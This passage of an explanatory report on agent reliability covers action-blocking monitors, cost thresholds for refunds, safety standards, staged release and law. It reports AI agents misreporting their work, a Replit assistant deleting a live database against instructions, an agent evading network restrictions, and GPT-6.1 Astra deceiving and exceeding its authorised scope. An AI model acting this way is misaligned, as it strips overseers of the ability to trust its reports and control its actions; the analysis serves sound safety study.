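The same researchers also tested monitors that check each action before it happens and block it if they estimate at least a 78% chance that it is wrong. One model wrongly interrupted at most 8.4% of correct runs but let through 17 of the 24 actions it should have blocked. Another let through only 6 but wrongly interrupted between 9.4% and 25.0% of correct runs, depending on the setting. With only 24 bad actions, the second model's true miss rate could plausibly be between 10% and 47%.

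### Who checks the monitor?

Every learned monitor described here has limits of its own. A sceptic can therefore object that self-assessment only moves the problem, because we now need to know when the monitor is competent, and a second monitor to check the first would raise the same question.

How much a monitor helps depends on whether it and the agent fail on the same requests. If the agent fails on 1% of requests and the monitor misses 10% of those failures, 0.1% of requests end in an undetected failure. The 10% has to be measured on the agent's own failures, because a monitor that misses 10% of planted errors might still miss all the cases the agent finds hard. Up to 1% of requests would then end in an undetected failure, the same as with no monitor.

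A monitor is likely to share some of the agent's errors, as with language models that vote on refunds. A forged receipt that fools the agent may also fool a monitor that examines the same photo. Suh and colleagues note that agents often give optimistic accounts of their own work, for example reporting that they clicked a button when the click missed, and that an evaluator who trusts such an account inherits its errors. They therefore gave one judge only the task and access to the computer's files, and had another describe the changes between screenshots without knowing what the agent intended. Even so, the second judge agreed with human reviewers on where the run had gone wrong in 9 of 10 cases where the failure was visible on the screen, but in none of the 6 where it wasn't. Another monitor that saw the same screen would probably have had the same trouble.

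A monitor can't establish its own reliability, but evaluators can check it against what actually happened, without needing another monitor. The simplest way is to treat the agent and its monitor as one system, run it on randomly sampled requests, and count a failure whenever it acts wrongly. This count reflects any overlap between the agent's mistakes and the monitor's. Evaluators should also report how often the system acts.

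Adding a monitor doesn't reduce the testing needed to prove a strong claim. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 5% of the agent's failures, the shop would need 59 failures, all detected. If the agent fails 1% of the time, that would take about 5,900 random requests. The shop could then claim that undetected failures occur in fewer than about 0.05% of requests. By the rule of three, it could make the same claim after about 6,000 random requests on which the combined system never acted wrongly. Searching for failures would be faster, but the monitor's detection rate on those may not hold for the failures that customers will cause.

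The monitor can also be ordinary software rather than a learned model. The software that keeps the agent within its operational design domain can check whether the customer has already received a refund for the order and whether the amount matches the price paid. These checks won't detect every bad refund, but a photograph or message that misleads the language model can't affect them in the same way.

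## How reliable is reliable enough

An agent with a known chance of success still needs a rule for when that chance is high enough to act. The simplest rule weighs the gain from success against the loss from failure.

### The cost of a wrong payment

Compared with not acting, suppose a success gains b and a failure loses c. If the agent succeeds with probability p, acting is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average. This is positive when

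p > c/(b + c)

If a success gains 1 and a failure loses 99, the agent should act only if its chance of success is above 99%.

For a refund, p is the probability that the customer's claim is valid. Suppose paying a valid $20 claim gains the shop $30, because the customer comes back, and paying an invalid one loses $20. The threshold for paying is then 20/(20 + 30), or 40%. For an $800 sofa, if paying a valid claim gains $200 and paying an invalid one loses $800, the threshold is 800/(800 + 200), or 80%.

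These thresholds seem low because the rule so far allows only two choices, paying and refusing. Now let the agent defer to staff, at a cost of d per request, and assume that the staff always decide correctly. They pay the valid claims and refuse the rest, so deferring is worth pb − d. The best choice then depends on p as follows:

- refuse if p is below d/b
- defer if p is between d/b and 1 − d/c
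- pay if p is above 1 − d/c

With a review cost of $4, the regions for the two refunds are:

| Refund | Refuse | Defer | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | Below 13% | 13% to 80% | Above 80% |
| $800 | Below 2% | 2% to 99.5% | Above 99.5% |

If a review costs more than bc/(b + c), deferring is never worthwhile. That limit is $12 for the small refund and $160 for the large one.

The agent in the earlier table of confidence thresholds reported between 30% and 95% confidence on 1,000 requests. If each request is for a $20 refund, wrong payments and reviews cost a total of $6,000 if the agent always pays, $4,000 if it always defers, and $2,800 if it pays only when it is at least 80% confident. For $800 refunds, the agent should never pay without a review, because its highest confidence is below the required 99.5%.

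The larger refund also requires more evidence. It takes 14 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that at least 80% of the claims in a group are valid, and 598 to show that at least 99.5% are.

The shop's figures also leave out the customer's loss. When the agent refuses a valid $800 claim, the customer loses $800 and the shop loses the $200 that the customer's loyalty was worth. Counting both raises b to $1,000 and lowers the point below which the agent should refuse from 2% to 0.4%. We think the shop should count both, since a rule based only on its own costs would lead it to refuse some customers because losing them costs it little.

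### How sure the shop must be

The tolerated failure rate and the confidence that the agent meets it are separate choices. GS and colleagues explain that the first reflects how much risk the user accepts and the second controls the uncertainty from limited testing.

Changing either number can change the verdict on the same data. Suppose the shop's agent completes 300 random requests without a failure. The upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.76% at 90% confidence, 0.99% at 95% and 1.52% at 99%, which gives these verdicts:

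| Tolerated failure rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 1% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 0.5% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The shop can derive the tolerated rate from the cost rule. The confidence it should demand depends on what would happen if it released an agent that is worse than the limit. 90% confidence may be plenty if the shop can switch the agent off next week with little harm done, but even 99% may be too low if the first failure could kill someone.

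When a decision puts only the shop's own money at risk, the cost rule doesn't need a confidence level. It needs only the average failure probability, given everything the shop knows. If every failure rate was equally plausible before the tests, the chance that the next request fails is 1/302, or 0.33%. That is within the 0.5% limit, even though every column in the table fails it. But the 0.33% depends on a prior belief that customers or a regulator may not share. The bound is a better basis for a decision that other people have to accept, because it doesn't depend on a prior.

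### An absolute target

When failures hurt people who had no part in the decision, a developer's estimate of its own gains and losses isn't enough. Regulators and courts use several other standards, including a fixed limit on the failure rate.

The best-known example is aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. For a failure that would seriously injure or kill a small number of the people on board, US and European guidance sets a limit of about one per ten million hours. Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from the accident record. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the total equally among them, which gave a limit of one per billion hours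 for each.

Other fields set even lower limits. Littlewood and Strigini mention a safety processor for urban trains that had to fail less than once in a trillion hours, and an American air-traffic computer that could be unavailable for no more than three seconds a year. They also point out that flight-control failures that affect safety are most likely at take-off and landing, so a limit per flight may make more sense than one per hour. For the shop, a limit per refund is more useful than one per hour.

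A fixed reliability target doesn't account for what happens if nobody uses the machine. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where the surgeons a robot would replace are known to fail quite often. A moderately dependable robot could lower the risk, and it could also operate in situations where a human surgeon can't. Suppose surgeons fail in 5% of operations of some kind and a robot fails in 3%. If robots were allowed only one failure in 1,000 operations, this one couldn't be used, and patients would suffer 20 more failures in every 1,000 operations than they would with the robot.

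Where testers can check whether a machine meets a fixed target, the target has the advantage that a developer can't pass by comparing its machine with an unusually bad alternative. But Littlewood and Strigini note that the aviation figure excludes software faults, so it is a poor precedent for demanding one failure in a billion from a learned agent.

### Parity with a competent human

The surgery example suggests a different standard, under which a machine may act if it does at least as well as a competent person. The shop could apply it by having experts check a random sample of refunds handled by staff. If the staff get 3% wrong, an agent that gets 2% wrong passes, provided both percentages come from the same mix of requests.

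Two systems with the same failure rate can do very different amounts of harm. If 20 employees each misjudge a different 1% of claims, a fraudster has to find the right trick and the right employee. If one agent handles all the claims, a trick that fools it works every time. People are also easier to hold responsible, and their mistakes are usually easier for colleagues to anticipate.

These differences are reasons to compare more than averages, such as how severe the failures are and how the worst-served customers fare, but they don't show that human performance is the wrong benchmark. It is harder to decide which humans to use as the benchmark. The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers, so a self-driving car could beat it and still be more dangerous than a sober, attentive person. Most proposals therefore specify a competent or careful human, as British law does for automated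 vehicles.

### Risk reduced as far as reasonably practicable

An agent that matches a competent person might still have a fault that its developer could fix for $100. British safety law would require the fix. Since a 1949 court case about a coal mine, employers have had to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a sensor for a warehouse robot costs $30,000 and prevents injuries valued at $20,000. This standard would probably require the sensor even though it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate.

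The standard has no fixed number, so two honest assessors can disagree. More seriously, a very dangerous machine could pass if nobody knows how to improve it at a reasonable cost. Britain's Health and Safety Executive therefore adds upper limits. In its published framework, a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, is normally intolerable however expensive the remedy. Below about 1 in a million, the regulator usually asks for no further reduction.

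We think the three standards work better together than separately. A sensible order is to rule out any risk above a fixed ceiling, then require the agent to do at least as well as a competent person, and then require every improvement whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The shop can use the plain cost rule for small refunds, where it mostly risks its own money.

### Reversibility, review and scale

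A mistake that can be undone does less harm, so the threshold for acting can be lower. If the shop can recover three quarters of its wrong $800 payments, the average loss from one falls to $200, and the threshold for paying without review drops from 99.5% to 98%. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant made by the software company Replit that deleted a live database although it had been instructed not to. With a recent backup, the same mistake might take an hour to fix.

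Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which Rabanser and four colleagues sent to the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes agents whose output a person approves from agents whose output is final. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful in the first role but unacceptable in the second. According to the response, ways to undo an agent's actions are especially important when no person checks them first.

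The value of review depends on how many errors the reviewer catches, though. If staff miss half of the wrong payments, the threshold for paying $800 without review falls from 99.5% to 99%, because each $4 review prevents half as much loss. The agent itself is no safer. A shop in this position should improve its reviews before dropping them.

Review after the fact also has to be fast. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm 15 minutes after an agent in training got around its network restrictions on 20 September 2026, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. An agent issuing ten refunds a minute would issue 1,500 in that time.

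Running more copies multiplies gains and losses equally, so it doesn't by itself change the cost rule, but it matters when the copies fail together. Suppose a company pays 10,000 refunds of $100 a day. If each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the company loses about $10,000 every day and can plan for it. If instead a bad update has a 1% chance each day of making every payment wrong, the average loss is the same, but the company loses $1 million on the day it happens. A company that couldn't survive that loss should cap total payments and update a few copies at a time.

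Scale also matters under an absolute target. If people will tolerate one disaster a year from an agent that handles ten million requests a year, each request can have at most a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a disaster.

### Release in stages

A developer can release an agent to a few users, or with little power, and give it more users or power as the evidence grows. Suppose the shop first lets its agent pay 300 refunds of up to $20, and a person checks each one afterwards. Even if every payment is wrong, the shop loses at most $6,000. If none is wrong, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. The shop can then allow 3,000 refunds of up to $100. If the bound is right, the expected loss is at most about $3,000. If those refunds are all correct too, the bound falls to about 0.1%.

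In general, the shop should limit each stage so that the number of actions times the bound on the failure rate times the largest possible loss is no more than it can afford to lose.

Raising the refund limit in stages works only if the early stages resemble the later ones. How the agent handles small refunds for late parcels gives little evidence of how it will handle refunds for sofas. The shop should therefore have the agent recommend decisions on sofas from the start, with staff making the payments, and record how often its recommendations are right. Each stage also has to last long enough for staff to discover failures. A customer may take a month to notice a wrong refund, and a fraudster may wait until the limit goes up.

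OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a much quicker staged release, in which a limited set of organisations gets access on the first day and all subscribers on ChatGPT's main paid plans get it over the following days. A few days of heavy use can reveal common faults, but not ones that take weeks to show.

Critics object that staged release tests an unproven machine on the public. Patients in a drug trial give consent, and an independent committee can stop the trial, but pedestrians near a driverless car haven't agreed to take part in a test. A developer can reply that every new machine has to be used around the public for the first time at some point, that a small release puts fewer people at risk than a large one, and that keeping the machine off the road leaves people at risk from human drivers.

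We think this reply justifies a release only after the developer has done the tests that don't involve the public, and only if the people exposed can expect to be at least as safe as before. The shop can tell customers that they are dealing with an agent, offer them a person instead and compensate them for the agent's mistakes. Pedestrians have no such choice, so a public authority should decide when driverless cars may start operating and when they must stop. Developers should also have to report what goes wrong. The Princeton response recommends a system like the one American pilots and air traffic controllers use to report incidents, so that companies can learn from each other's failures.

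### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. They must also test the system against measures and probability thresholds that they set in advance, but the Act doesn't specify what those thresholds should be.

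These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. A refund agent is probably not on the high-risk list, but an agent that decides who gets credit would be.

Rules for automated driving are more specific. The United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping requires a car to avoid any cut-in collision that a model of a careful human driver would avoid. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 to start braking. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

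The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles also suggest a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. At 30 miles an hour, the American road death rate given earlier is about one per three million hours, so the European limit is roughly three times stricter, though American and European roads differ. The United States does not require federal approval before sale, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the equipment standards. California also requires permits in stages, first for testing with a safety driver, then for testing without one, and then for public service.

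### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies that build general-purpose agents mostly set their own standards for reliability. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and how it reports its work.

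The model had also got better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports Jain's comment that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. If greater persistence lets an agent finish ten more tasks in every hundred but makes it overstep its authority in one more, the change is worthwhile only if the harm from that overstep is smaller than the benefit of the ten finished tasks. The harm from an unnecessary web search might be, but the harm from a break-in at another company would not.

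Results on this kind of behaviour depend heavily on the test. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. But Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation. The 0% is good evidence of improvement on one kind of task, but a company that relied on it alone would have misjudged how the model behaves on another.

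OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. By then it had also resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary that quotes OpenAI's safety report, reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

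According to the commentary, similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models learn to recognise them. This worry is reasonable, but a model that recognises a test may still behave the same way outside it.

Comparing each model with its predecessor can also hide a gradual decline in reliability. If a company accepts a model that oversteps its authority 20% more often than the last one, and does the same with the next three, the rate will have doubled after four releases, although no single increase looked alarming. A limit set before the tests and kept the same for every version would prevent this.
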